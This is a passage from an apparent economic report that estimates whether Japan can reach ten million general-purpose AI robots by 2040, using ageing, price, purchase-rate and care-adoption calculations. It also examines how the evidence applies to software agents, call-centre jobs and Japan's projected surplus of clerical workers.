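The strategy covers general-purpose robots of every form, so a wheeled cart that finds its own way around a hospital could count towards the target. The strategy doesn't deal directly with self-driving cars and drones, but some of the roadmap's examples are drones, so the boundary is unclear. Some press reports wrongly presented the target as one for humanoids. Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040*, for example, describes a plan to produce "a vast number of humanoid robots".

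The word "introduce" is also ambiguous. It could mean that ten million robots will be at work in 2040, or that employers will have bought ten million by then, including some they have already scrapped. The calculations below use the first, stricter meaning.

The policy package accompanying the strategy refers to a separate target for each of the 18 fields. The published numbers given earlier for six fields, from small-batch manufacturing to care, add up to 6.85 million. The other 3.15 million would have to work in places such as hotels, restaurants, hospitals and farms.

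Ten million robots would be about one for every seven people now in work. The target includes 2.21 million for manufacturing, or about 2,200 AI robots for every 10,000 of Japan's roughly 10 million factory workers. South Korea leads the world with 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its *Press Releases* (2026). Japanese factories would need about twice that density in AI robots, in addition to the industrial robots they already have.

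### The money and the role of Noetra

Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*, citing the news site Cryptopolitan, reports that public and private investment in physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the real world, is to total 10.5 trillion yen by 2040. That comes to about 1 million yen for each of the ten million robots. At 5 million yen each, the price in the earlier cost example, the robots would cost 50 trillion yen, and employers would have to pay most of it.

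The best-funded project so far is for software. The industry ministry will give 387.3 billion yen to a project led by Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). AFP cites reports that state support could reach $6.1 billion (about 1 trillion yen) over five years, depending on results.

Noetra will develop a general AI model that handles text, images, video and sound, and make it available to other companies. It has 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Robot developers could then use Noetra's model to train smaller models that turn what a robot sees into movements. The government wants a Japanese model partly so that manufacturers can use their factory data without sending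 it abroad.

Noetra's schedule leaves little time before 2040. The company plans to start running its own computing centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, in June 2028. It hopes to have a model that understands space and other physical properties by fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. Companies don't have to wait for Noetra, because they can use foreign models, and the AI Robot Association plans to publish a test version of a Japanese robot-control model around June 2027. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, nevertheless calls the company a "last chance" for Japan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*.

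### How many robots would ageing add?

Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of countries gives a rough estimate of how many robots Japan would add because of ageing alone. Their main result is 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand industrial workers for every 10 points of ageing.

The official projection is that the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age will rise by about 14 between 2025 and 2040. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead compare people aged 56 and over with those aged 21 to 55. Their measure should rise faster because the younger group is shrinking quickly. The calculation assumes a rise of 30 points in their measure and about 15 million workers in manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities.

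1. Thirty points of ageing add 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 robots per thousand workers.
2. For 15 million workers, that makes 4.8 × 15,000 = 72,000 robots.

The confidence interval around the 1.6 estimate gives a range of about 32,000 to 117,000 robots. Even if the same effect applied to all 68.5 million people in work, which the study gives no reason to expect, ageing would add only about 330,000 robots.

This estimate covers only the extra robots that ageing causes, not those that firms would buy anyway, and it reflects the machines on sale between 1993 and 2014. Other influences can also easily outweigh ageing. Japan installed 36,219 industrial robots in 2025, 19 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Japanese robot makers sold well abroad, and their orders rose by 25.7 percent that year, but demand at home stayed weak, especially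 from carmakers, according to M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

### How far would prices have to fall?

Adachi and colleagues found that a 1 percent fall in robot prices increased the number of robots in Japanese industries by 1.54 percent. If this held at any scale, the number of robots *N* and their price *P* would be related by

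*N*₂₀₄₀/*N*₂₀₂₄ = (*P*₂₀₄₀/*P*₂₀₂₄)^(−1.54).

Japan had 450,500 industrial robots in use in 2024, according to The Robot Report. Ten million is 22.2 times as many. With a price elasticity of 1.54, the price would have to fall by 87 percent, to 22.2^(−1/1.54) ≈ 0.13 of its starting level. That is a fall of about 13 percent a year for 14 years. Adding all the robots installed in 2025, without subtracting any that firms retired, reduces the required fall only to 86 percent.

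| Assumed price elasticity | Fall in price needed for ten million robots |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% |
| 1.54 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 79% |

Prices could fall this far. An 87 percent reduction would cut the price of Agility's Digit v5 from 30 million yen to about 4 million. That is slightly less than the company hopes to spend on parts alone for each robot when it makes 10,000 a year. Unitree already sells its small R1 humanoid for about 900,000 yen. But a low price only helps an employer if the robot can do the job.

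It is less certain that buyers would respond as the formula implies. Adachi and colleagues compared industries with one another, so their elasticity measures how much more robot use grew where prices fell faster, not how many robots the whole country would buy if prices fell everywhere. Welding robots kept getting cheaper after 1997, yet the total number of robots in Japan stopped growing. The estimate also includes the effect of technical improvements that came with lower prices. And it applies to factories, while most of the ten million robots would work elsewhere.

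### How many robots would Japan need each year?

Ten million robots over the 14 years from 2027 to 2040 is an average of 714,000 a year. That is about 20 times the number of industrial robots Japan installed in 2025, and more than the whole world installed that year. The table compares this rate with current sales. The figures for service robots and humanoids come from the IFR's September 2026 announcement, which LiveNews.co.nz reprinted as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

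| Robots installed or sold in a year | Number |
|---|---|
| Full-size humanoids, world, 2025 | about 7,000 |
| Industrial robots, Japan, 2025 | 36,219 |
| Professional service robots, world, 2025 | almost 250,000 |
| Industrial robots, China, 2025 | 354,000 |
| Industrial robots, world, 2025 | over 600,000 |
| **AI robots, Japan, average needed for the target** | **714,000** |
| Industrial robots, world, forecast for 2029 | 806,000 |
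| **AI robots, Japan, 2036–2040, if each lasts five years** | **2,000,000** |

The last row accounts for robots wearing out. If a robot lasts five years, as Agility assumes, every robot bought before 2036 will be out of use by the end of 2040. Employers would then have to buy all ten million between 2036 and 2040, or 2 million a year. If robots lasted 12 years, as statisticians assume for industrial robots, employers would have to replace far fewer of them by 2040.

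The government's market goal provides another check. The strategy expects the world market for these robots to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040, presumably in yearly sales. Japan installed about 6 percent of the world's industrial robots in 2025. If it also bought 6 percent of the AI robots by value, it would spend 3.6 trillion yen a year. That would buy two million robots a year if they cost an average of 1.8 million yen each. So the two goals are compatible if the typical robot is fairly cheap, which is more likely for a simple wheeled cart than for a humanoid.

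### What if they spread like care equipment?

Nursing homes show how quickly employers adopt new machines when the government pays part of the cost. New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few potential buyers remain. In the standard version of this curve, the ratio of owners to non-owners grows by the same percentage every year.

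The share of residential and overnight care services with monitoring equipment rose from 30.0 to 47.2 percent in three years, so the ratio of owners to non-owners rose from 0.43 to 0.89, or 28 percent a year. Transfer aids spread more slowly, from 7.7 percent of nursing homes in 2017 to 15.8 percent of residential services in 2025, which raised the same ratio by about 11 percent a year. The 2017 and 2025 surveys aren't fully comparable, so the true pace may differ.

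The table is based on three assumptions: Japan has 50,000 residential services, 1 percent of them have general-purpose robots in 2030, and each of those has five robots.

| Pace of adoption | Services with a robot in 2040 | Robots in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| As slow as transfer aids | 3% | about 7,000 |
| As fast as monitoring | 10% | about 26,000 |
| Government target for care | — | 700,000 |

Even if robots spread as fast as monitoring equipment did, half of the services would not have one until about 2049. To reach the target, each of the 50,000 services would need 14 robots by 2040. If all 18 fields missed their targets by the same proportion as care does in this calculation, Japan would have between 100,000 and 370,000 AI robots in 2040.

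Care probably understates how fast robots will spread in other fields, because factories and warehouses are likely to adopt general-purpose robots earlier. But current subsidies would cover a much smaller share of the price of a 5-million-yen robot than of a bed sensor. The starting share also matters a great deal. If 5 percent of services had a robot in 2030 instead of 1 percent, the faster pace would take the share to 38 percent by 2040.

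### Why the four answers differ

The calculations answer different questions, and each stretches the evidence in a different place.

| Calculation | Result | Assumption it stretches most |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | About 72,000 extra industrial robots | Robots stay as limited as they were in 1993–2014 |
| Price | Ten million needs a price fall of 87% | Differences between factories hold for the whole economy |
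| Yearly purchases | 714,000 a year, or up to 2 million with replacements | How long robots last |
| Care adoption | 7,000–26,000 care robots | A new kind of machine spreads like bed sensors and hoists |

The estimates based on ageing and care adoption are small because they extrapolate from past trends. They are the better guides if general-purpose robots prove only slightly more useful than existing machines. The price calculation allows for a much larger market, but it works backwards from the target, so it can't show that anyone will reach it. The arithmetic of yearly purchases is the hardest to dispute because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what employers want. It shows that reaching ten million robots by 2040 would require a new mass market, and that reviving Japan's existing robot industry would fall well short.

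### Past targets and forecasts

The government has missed ambitious robot targets before. Its New Robot Strategy of 2015 aimed to double Japan's production of factory robots to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020, and to raise production of robots for services and other fields twentyfold over the same period, from 60 billion yen to 1.2 trillion.

Orders for Japanese industrial robots were only 1.05 trillion yen in 2025, five years after the deadline. The Japan Robot Association expects 1.22 trillion in 2026, according to M Report, so the industry may reach the factory target six years late. Exports were the main reason for the growth in 2025, and exported robots do not relieve labour shortages in Japan.

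The result was worse outside factories. In its 2026 strategy, the government concedes that growth in the domestic market there was limited. It says the 2015 strategy and a 2019 plan helped companies and universities work together and produced some successful trials, but robots did not spread as widely as it had hoped. It attributes this to a shortage of system integrators able to automate difficult jobs, and to robot makers never getting enough orders to keep production stable.

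The new strategy tries to fix this by supporting both buyers and makers. Besides government purchases, it offers large private customers help with the risk of long-term orders. This is a sensible response to the earlier failure, but the government has also greatly raised its ambitions before showing that the new approach works at a smaller scale.

Industry forecasts for Japan have also been too optimistic. The Robot Report noted in 2025 that the IFR expected Japanese demand for industrial robots to grow by a low single-digit percentage that year. Demand fell by 19 percent instead. One bad year is weak evidence about 2040, but it shows how uncertain even a forecast for the current year can be.

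### Why robots could spread faster than before

A buyer can spread the cost of a general-purpose robot over many tasks, and its maker can sell the same model to hospitals, hotels and warehouses. If that works, demand that was too scattered to support a product in 2015 could add up to a large market.

Skills may also spread more cheaply. With conventional robots, an integrator had to program each movement and often build fixtures to hold the parts. A learned skill can go to every compatible robot as a software update. If teaching a robot to unload a certain kind of trolley costs 50 million yen, the cost per robot is 5 million yen when ten robots use the skill and 5,000 yen when 10,000 do. The robots also record data as they work, which the developer can use to improve the skill for all of them. This feedback is central to the government's plan, and it could make growth speed up as more robots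 go to work. Studies of older robots could not have captured this effect.

Chinese factories could supply more machines than Japanese makers can yet produce. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the IFR reports that Chinese makers supplied 55 percent of them. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If China makes robots as cheaply as this scale suggests, Japan could acquire a large number without building most of them.

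That would conflict with another aim of the strategy, which is to win more than 30 percent of the world market for Japanese companies and avoid depending too much on any one country. Security firms already face pressure to buy expensive Japanese robots. If the government extends this pressure to hospitals, warehouses and infrastructure, it will support domestic makers but slow adoption.

AI could also speed up robotics research. AI systems can write control software, propose designs for hands and joints, and train thousands of simulated robots at once. If this brought forward the fine hand movements that the government expects only after 2030, robots could do far more jobs by 2040. AI would speed up the physical parts of the research less. Someone still has to build and test the hand, and a robot that grips a wet plate perfectly in simulation may drop a real one. The strategy therefore calls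 for test sites that imitate real workplaces.

In a task-based model, these changes make robots feasible for more tasks or cheaper at each one. They don't require employers to behave differently from those in the earlier studies. Within a few years, a capable general-purpose robot could put many Japanese employers in the position of California's tomato growers, who automated almost at once when they lost their workers.

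### What would slow them down

Supervising ten million robots would take about 830,000 full-time workers. On the earlier assumptions, each robot runs 3,000 hours a year and needs 3 minutes of a worker's time per hour, which adds up to 1.5 billion hours of supervision, with a full-time job counted as 1,800 hours a year. At 30 percent of human speed, the robots would do the work of 5 million people, a net gain of more than 4 million workers. But if each robot needed 15 minutes of help per hour, supervision would take about 4.2 million workers and offset most of the work the robots did.

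Many humanoids are not yet close to the lower figure. In the announcement reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, the IFR says most current uses are specialised and often require a person to control the robot remotely. It also attributes slow adoption to unresolved safety rules, training and maintenance costs, and doubts about whether humanoids pay for themselves, especially in factories.

Installing robots also takes labour. If each robot took 20 working days to set up, 714,000 robots a year would occupy about 60,000 full-time installers. If it took two days, 6,000 would be enough. The number of system integrators could therefore limit the pace of adoption for years unless users learn to set up robots themselves. The strategy aims for workers to be able to instruct robots in ordinary language, but predicts that specialists will remain essential where safety or complex equipment is involved.

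Safety approval adds delay that better software can't remove by itself. Japan still has to settle how to certify robots that work near people, and who is liable when a maker, an integrator and an employer have all changed how a robot behaves. Once certification exists, it could speed up adoption, because cautious hospitals and insurers could rely on it. But requiring new approval for every software update would remove much of the advantage of shared skills.

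Another obstacle is that the largest target depends on small firms. At the density implied for manufacturing, a workshop with 20 employees would have four or five AI robots, and firms of that size often have nobody who could maintain so many.

### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts cover AI robots in Japan, and global forecasts disagree mostly about when growth will speed up. In September 2026, the IFR predicted that yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide would grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. For Japan, it expects slight growth and thinks a major recovery is unlikely in the short to medium term. These IFR forecasts cover conventional factory robots, so a boom in general-purpose machines could still happen.

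Analysts at Morgan Stanley were much more optimistic in 2025, forecasting over a billion humanoids in use worldwide by 2050. But they expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s, and Japan would need faster growth before then to meet its target. If the number of robots grew by the same percentage each year from the government's 2030 goals to ten million in 2040, Japan would already have nearly 2 million by 2035.

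The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are training humanoids mainly on video, which lacks the touch information that skilled hands depend on. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people, with wheels instead of legs, for example. If he is right, many current products will fail, but Japan could still meet its target, which doesn't require robots to have a human form.

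Both forecasts predate the robot results of 2026. Factory robots have since matched or beaten people at a few repetitive tasks, which supports the optimists. The low success rates of robots in unfamiliar homes are closer to what Brooks would expect.

### Slow, middle and fast

The scenarios below count general-purpose robots of every form at work in Japan. They differ in how many there are at the end of 2030 and how quickly the number grows after that. The last column assumes that each robot lasts five years.

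| Scenario | Robots in 2030 | Yearly growth, 2030–2040 | Robots in 2040 | Purchases in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30,000 | 13% | about 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 25% | about 930,000 | 280,000 |
| Fast | 350,000 | 40% | about 10 million | 3.5 million |

The starting numbers for the slow and middle scenarios are guesses. The fast scenario starts from the published 2030 targets, which add up to 347,000. The slow growth rate matches Japan's robot boom between 1982 and 1997, when the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers rose sixfold. The middle rate is close to the growth in worldwide sales of professional service robots in 2025, but it would have to last a decade.

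In the slow scenario, general-purpose robots carry goods and clean floors in large, orderly buildings but need frequent help elsewhere. Simpler machines do most of the repetitive work for less money. Signs of this scenario would be robots that still depend on remote operators in 2028, trials that end when their subsidies end, and a long delay in safety certification.

The middle scenario requires robots that work at about half human speed, cost 3 to 5 million yen and need a few minutes of help per hour. Large factories and warehouses would buy most of them, followed by retail chains and hospitals, while few care homes would let them lift residents. By 2029, warehouses would be placing repeat orders without special subsidies, one worker would look after ten or more robots, and the price of a robot that can do the same work would be falling by around 10 percent a year.

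The fast scenario requires several things to happen within about four years. A typical robot would have to cost under 2 million yen, learn a new job in minutes and recover from most of its own mistakes. The government would have to approve software updates quickly. It would also have to accept large numbers of imported robots, unless Japanese makers expanded extraordinarily fast. Employers would need to find uses for robots in small workshops, restaurants and homes for older people, because big sites alone can't absorb ten million. The clearest early sign would be Japanese purchases of more than 100,000 general-purpose robots a year by 2030. Another would be robots doing much of the work in robot factories, which would ease the limits on supply.

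The middle scenario is the most likely on present evidence. The chance of reaching ten million by 2040 is perhaps one in ten, and depends mostly on how quickly AI improves robots' hands and reliability. The odds should be much clearer by the end of 2030. If Japan has 100,000 robots by then instead of 350,000, their number will have to grow by 58 percent a year to reach ten million in 2040.

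## Does the evidence on robots carry over to software agents?

The estimates that link ageing to robots are a poor guide to software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer. Agents compete mainly with office workers, whom ageing doesn't make scarce in the same way, and firms can adopt them without buying or installing machines. The task-based model still applies, and it suggests that in Japan agents will save the most labour in clerical work, where the government already expects a surplus of workers in 2040.

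### Why ageing predicts robots but not computers

Ageing countries import more robots and automatic machine tools but not more computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo reported this in their 2018 draft, which gave more weight to countries with large imports, and again in the published article, which gave more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors. The estimated increase in robot imports from a 20-point rise in ageing was 46 percent in the draft and 64 percent in the article, but neither version found a relationship between ageing and computer imports.

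Exports and patents follow the same pattern. Ageing countries don't export relatively more computers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing has either no link or a negative link with patents for computers, nanotechnology or medicines. These comparisons include Japan, which is missing from the import data.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines can take over only production tasks, so they don't compete with the older workers who do office work. The two economists add that computers often help people with existing tasks and automate a smaller set of them.

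A simple extension of the model adds a software agent that can do office work. As with robots, a firm would decide whether to adopt the agent by comparing its cost with a worker's wage, allowing for how much work each does. Suppose output is √(*L* × *S*), where *L* is the number of production workers and *S* the number of office workers, and each group earns half of it. If ageing turns a workforce of 60 production and 40 office workers into one of 50 and 50, the production wage rises by about 22 percent and the office wage falls by about 18 percent. The lower office wage would give firms less reason to adopt agents, so ageing would slow their adoption even though it speeds up the adoption of robots.

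This prediction is too simple for Japan. Many office workers are young, and an employer who can't find enough graduates has a reason to try an agent. If agents do mostly entry-level work, ageing could still encourage their use by making graduates scarce, an effect the model leaves out.

The computer result is also limited as evidence about agents, because it concerns hardware traded between 1996 and 2015, nearly all of which needed a person to operate it. An agent takes over the whole task, which makes it more like a robot. A Japanese firm that rents an agent from an American company also imports no computer, so trade data of this kind would not include the agent.

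### Agents compete with a different group of workers

The industry ministry has estimated how AI and robots could change the number of workers employers need. The table gives three cases from its *Estimates of the Employment Structure in 2040* (2026), which draws on research by the institute RIETI. The ministry regards the faster case as uncertain.

| Workers needed in 2040 (millions) | No generative AI or similar technology | Main projection | Faster progress in AI and robots |
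|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 15.3 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Workers who carry and move goods | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Health-care support and similar workers | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Clerical work shrinks by 32 percent in the main projection and 56 percent in the faster one, while support work in health care shrinks by 2 and 16 percent. Within clerical jobs, the ministry expects machines to take over coordinating and analysing requirements more easily than face-to-face discussion or group work. In jobs that deal with people, the hardest tasks to replace include listening, reading someone's reactions and taking responsibility for their safety.

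The Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2026) scores occupations separately for software and for robots. Its robot score rises with repetitive physical work and routine carrying, and falls with physical contact, unpredictable surroundings and delicate handwork. The institute assumes that software could eventually replace 25 percent of the average worker's labour and robots 15 percent. It based these assumed averages on earlier studies of automation potential, so the scores are more useful for comparing occupations than for predicting how many jobs will be lost.

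Both exercises use separate estimates for different kinds of work, which is necessary because a single automation effect estimated from welding robots would predict losses in the wrong occupations.

### What an agent costs to use

A general-purpose robot can cost 5 million yen before it does any work, whereas an office can try a software agent for a fee and stop the same afternoon. The agent's main expenses are that fee and the staff time spent checking its results, so its success rate matters at least as much as its price.

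OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents perform on AI research. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

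Let *p* be the success rate, *c* the agent's fee, *r* the cost of checking its work, and *w* the cost of having a person do the task. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the average cost of trying the agent first is

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

This is less than *w* only if *c* + *r* is less than *pw*. The table applies the rule to a three-hour task that costs 9,000 yen when a person does it. It uses two of OpenAI's figures, 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

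| Success rate | Most the firm can spend on the agent and checking (yen) | Longest worthwhile check if the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (tasks of 2–4 hours, March) | 2,070 | 41 minutes |
| 25% (serving code) | 2,250 | 45 minutes |
| 46% (tasks of 2–4 hours, October) | 4,140 | 83 minutes |
| 79% (monitoring) | 7,110 | 142 minutes |

The rule assumes that the person checking notices every failure. It is easy to see when a robot drops a crate, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months. The true limits are lower for work in which errors are serious and hard to spot.

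The amount a firm could afford to spend on such a task doubled in seven months. By comparison, the worker shortage in the earlier welder example raised pay by about 8 percent, which was enough to make the firm buy a machine. Wages still matter to a firm choosing between a person and an agent, but such rapid improvement in capability can easily outweigh local differences in the supply of workers. A study that explains adoption by ageing would then miss most of what drives it.

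Software agents are also easier to copy than robots. Robots can share a learned skill, but someone still has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. Once an agent can process one company's invoices reliably, thousands of companies can use it the next day, as long as there is enough computing power to run it.

Heavy use is expensive, though. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about 360,000 yen at the rate of 150 yen to the dollar used earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI owns the models and doesn't pay list prices, so few Japanese offices would find it worthwhile to use this much. An agent's cost depends almost entirely on how much work a firm gives it, whereas a robot's purchase price is the same whether it runs for two hours a day or twenty.

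In *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure*, Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino estimate how AI and robots will change employment in Japan by 2040. Their model, based mainly on Acemoglu's work, allows for falling AI and robot prices and for a link between a firm's size and its technology. Their estimates depend on how fast those prices fall, which economists can't infer from past sales of welding robots.

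### Why the local method breaks down

Studies of robots and jobs often compare commuting zones, the areas within which most people live and work. This is reasonable for industrial robots, because a robot that welds car doors in Nagoya takes over work from people who live nearby.

An agent has no such location. Suppose an insurer in Tokyo starts using agents to answer questions about claims and closes a call centre in another prefecture. A study that assigned the agents to Tokyo would find no job losses there. It would count the other prefecture as a place without agents, so the jobs lost there would make Tokyo look better by comparison, and agents could appear to be good for local employment.

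Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking at the occupations of each area's residents. This measures how much of the local work an agent could do, but not whether any employer uses one.

AI can also move work between countries. Research from about ten years ago, cited in Fortune (2026), found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour, since lower language barriers make it easier to work across borders.

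Japan could be especially exposed to this change. Companies that serve Japanese customers need staff who speak Japanese, which has probably protected many Japanese office jobs from foreign competition. If translation becomes good enough, a clerk in Osaka could lose work to a person in Manila who uses AI, even if no software agent does the job alone. A comparison of Japanese commuting zones would not show whether work was lost to foreign workers using AI or to agents working alone.

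### Nobody ships an agent

Statisticians can count industrial robots from suppliers' sales because each robot sold works for years. A user can start a software agent, give it ten minutes of work and shut it down, so a count of agents would mean very little.

Usage records are an alternative source of evidence. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a coding tool and now also does other computer work. The number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

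The amount of text the models produce, measured in small units called tokens, grew even faster. OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and its median legal employee generated 13 times as many. This doesn't mean the researchers got 50 times as much done, because an agent may write thousands of tokens while trying approaches that don't work.

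Spending has the same weakness. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' use at the prices that outside developers pay. Measured this way, use doubled roughly every month, but the success rate on tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. The factory studies had a reasonably clear quantity and price, so they could estimate how many more robots firms bought when prices fell by 1 percent. For agents, the answer would depend on whether use was measured in users, tokens, spending or finished tasks.

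The logs also come from OpenAI, which sells the products being studied. Johnston and colleagues all work for the company or took part as paid contractors, and they study only its products. Robot statistics also rely on figures from manufacturers, but a trade body combines reports from many competing companies.

### Call centres since the arrival of chatbots

Call centres are one of the clearest tests so far, because AI companies sell software to answer customers' questions. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates that global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

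The timing alone could be a coincidence, so comparing call centres with similar jobs is more informative. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office and administrative work. After the launch of ChatGPT, it stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump would have hurt both. Companies may also have moved customers to apps and websites at the same time, which would reduce calls, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

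The decline started in high-income countries. Their populations are older on average, but they also pay call-centre workers more, so automating a call saves more money. Ageing therefore isn't necessary to explain the pattern.

Outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines. In 2025 the industry employed about 1.9 million people, added about 60,000 workers and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with the global decline because the Philippine figures include other business services and IT, and companies may be moving work there from more expensive countries while automating some of it. Some of the experts Fortune interviewed expect AI to create enough extra business to support employment, while others think call centres will survive because the technology still has weaknesses.

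The formula for displacement and scale effects gives the extra business needed to offset the lost jobs. Revelio Labs reports that the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If a 25 percent saving displaces 30 percent of the workers, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1.7. If a 50 percent saving displaces 60 percent of them, the elasticity has to be above 3. Cheaper support may persuade companies to offer it at night or in more languages, but customers won't phone their bank two and a half times as often just because each call costs the bank less.

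### Office jobs and young workers

Evidence on office work more broadly is harder to interpret. In the United States, employment in the main white-collar industries, such as finance and business services, has been falling since late 2022, although their output keeps growing. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes this to companies reversing excessive hiring from the pandemic, streamlining their operations, and automating work, including with AI.

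Agents probably didn't cause the early losses, because OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, more than two years after the decline began. Chatbots could have contributed from 2023, but companies that had hired too many people would have cut jobs at about that time anyway.

Goldman Sachs also found that jobs have grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the Korean news site Newsway (2026). The slowdown is most visible in call centres and in jobs for new recruits. Junior staff often do the simple, well-defined tasks that agents handle best. But firms that want to shrink for any reason can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss people, so a downturn would commonly reduce openings for beginners too.

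To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare similar young workers in the same firms, some in jobs that AI can do and others in jobs it can't. A general hiring freeze would affect both groups. If only the jobs that AI can do disappeared, and kept disappearing after the firm started growing again, AI would be the more likely cause.

Japanese users of AI mostly see it as adding to what they can do rather than making their skills obsolete, according to the OECD, although many expect their jobs to require different abilities within ten years. Users in Kyushu and Okinawa are the most hopeful that AI will create jobs, while those in Kinki, the region around Osaka, expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. These answers come from people who already use AI at work, so they would leave out anyone who has lost a job to it.

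### Too many clerks and too few factory workers

The industry ministry projects that in 2040 Japan will have too many office workers and too few people for physical and technical work. It expects the total number of workers to fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million. It doesn't expect a large overall shortage, because AI, robots and better skills would together make up for about 2 million workers. The table shows the main groups, in millions.

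| Occupation | Workers in 2022 | Needed in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Professional and technical | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| – of whom specialists who put AI and robots to use | 2.36 | 7.82 | 4.43 | −3.39 |
| Hands-on work, such as production, construction and services | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
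| – of whom production workers | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |

This projection is much more optimistic than that of Recruit Works, which projects a shortage of 11 million workers for the same year. The ministry assumes that domestic investment reaches 200 trillion yen a year, the economy grows by 1.7 percent a year after inflation, and companies make good use of AI and robots. It also uses labour-supply estimates that include foreign workers.

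The ministry estimates how many people will be available for each occupation by extending past trends, so the number available for clerical work rises slightly even though the whole workforce shrinks by 6 percent. If the clerical workforce shrank by 6 percent as well, the surplus would be about 3.3 million instead of 4.37 million. In reality, some people would also choose other work because offices had fewer openings and worse pay, so the surplus isn't a forecast of how many clerks will be unemployed.

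Clerical employment would have to shrink by about 1.9 percent a year to fall from 14.55 million in 2022 to 10.39 million in 2040. If office careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of clerks retire each year, so employers could reach the 2040 figure by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. Japanese factories seem to have adjusted to robots in this way, since routine work declined mainly among younger workers.

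In the ministry's faster case, employers would need only 6.8 million clerks by 2040, which requires clerical employment to fall by 4.1 percent a year. Retirement alone wouldn't reduce it that quickly, so even if offices stopped recruiting altogether, some clerks would have to change jobs or lose them. If clerical employment was still at its 2022 level in 2026, it would then have to fall even faster, by 5.3 percent a year, to reach 6.8 million by 2040.

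### Could surplus clerks fill the vacancies?

The clerical surplus is larger than the shortage of hands-on workers, but the two groups differ in education and live in different places. About 1.8 million of the surplus clerks would be humanities and social-science graduates, while production work would be short of 420,000 people from technical high schools. The Tokyo area would have a total surplus of 1.93 million workers, most of them clerical, while Tohoku would be short of 530,000 workers and Hokkaido of 410,000.

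Moving people to other jobs within the firm, as Japanese manufacturers have often done, would help less here. The ministry expects manufacturing to be short of 400,000 clerks as well as 2.56 million hands-on workers, so the surplus clerks mostly work in other industries. A bank, for example, has no production jobs to offer its surplus clerks.

The evidence on people who leave call centres abroad is also discouraging. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, so many moved from one exposed occupation to another. Japanese clerks may fare better because employers are short of staff, but a 50-year-old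 accountant may still be unable or unwilling to lift nursing-home residents.

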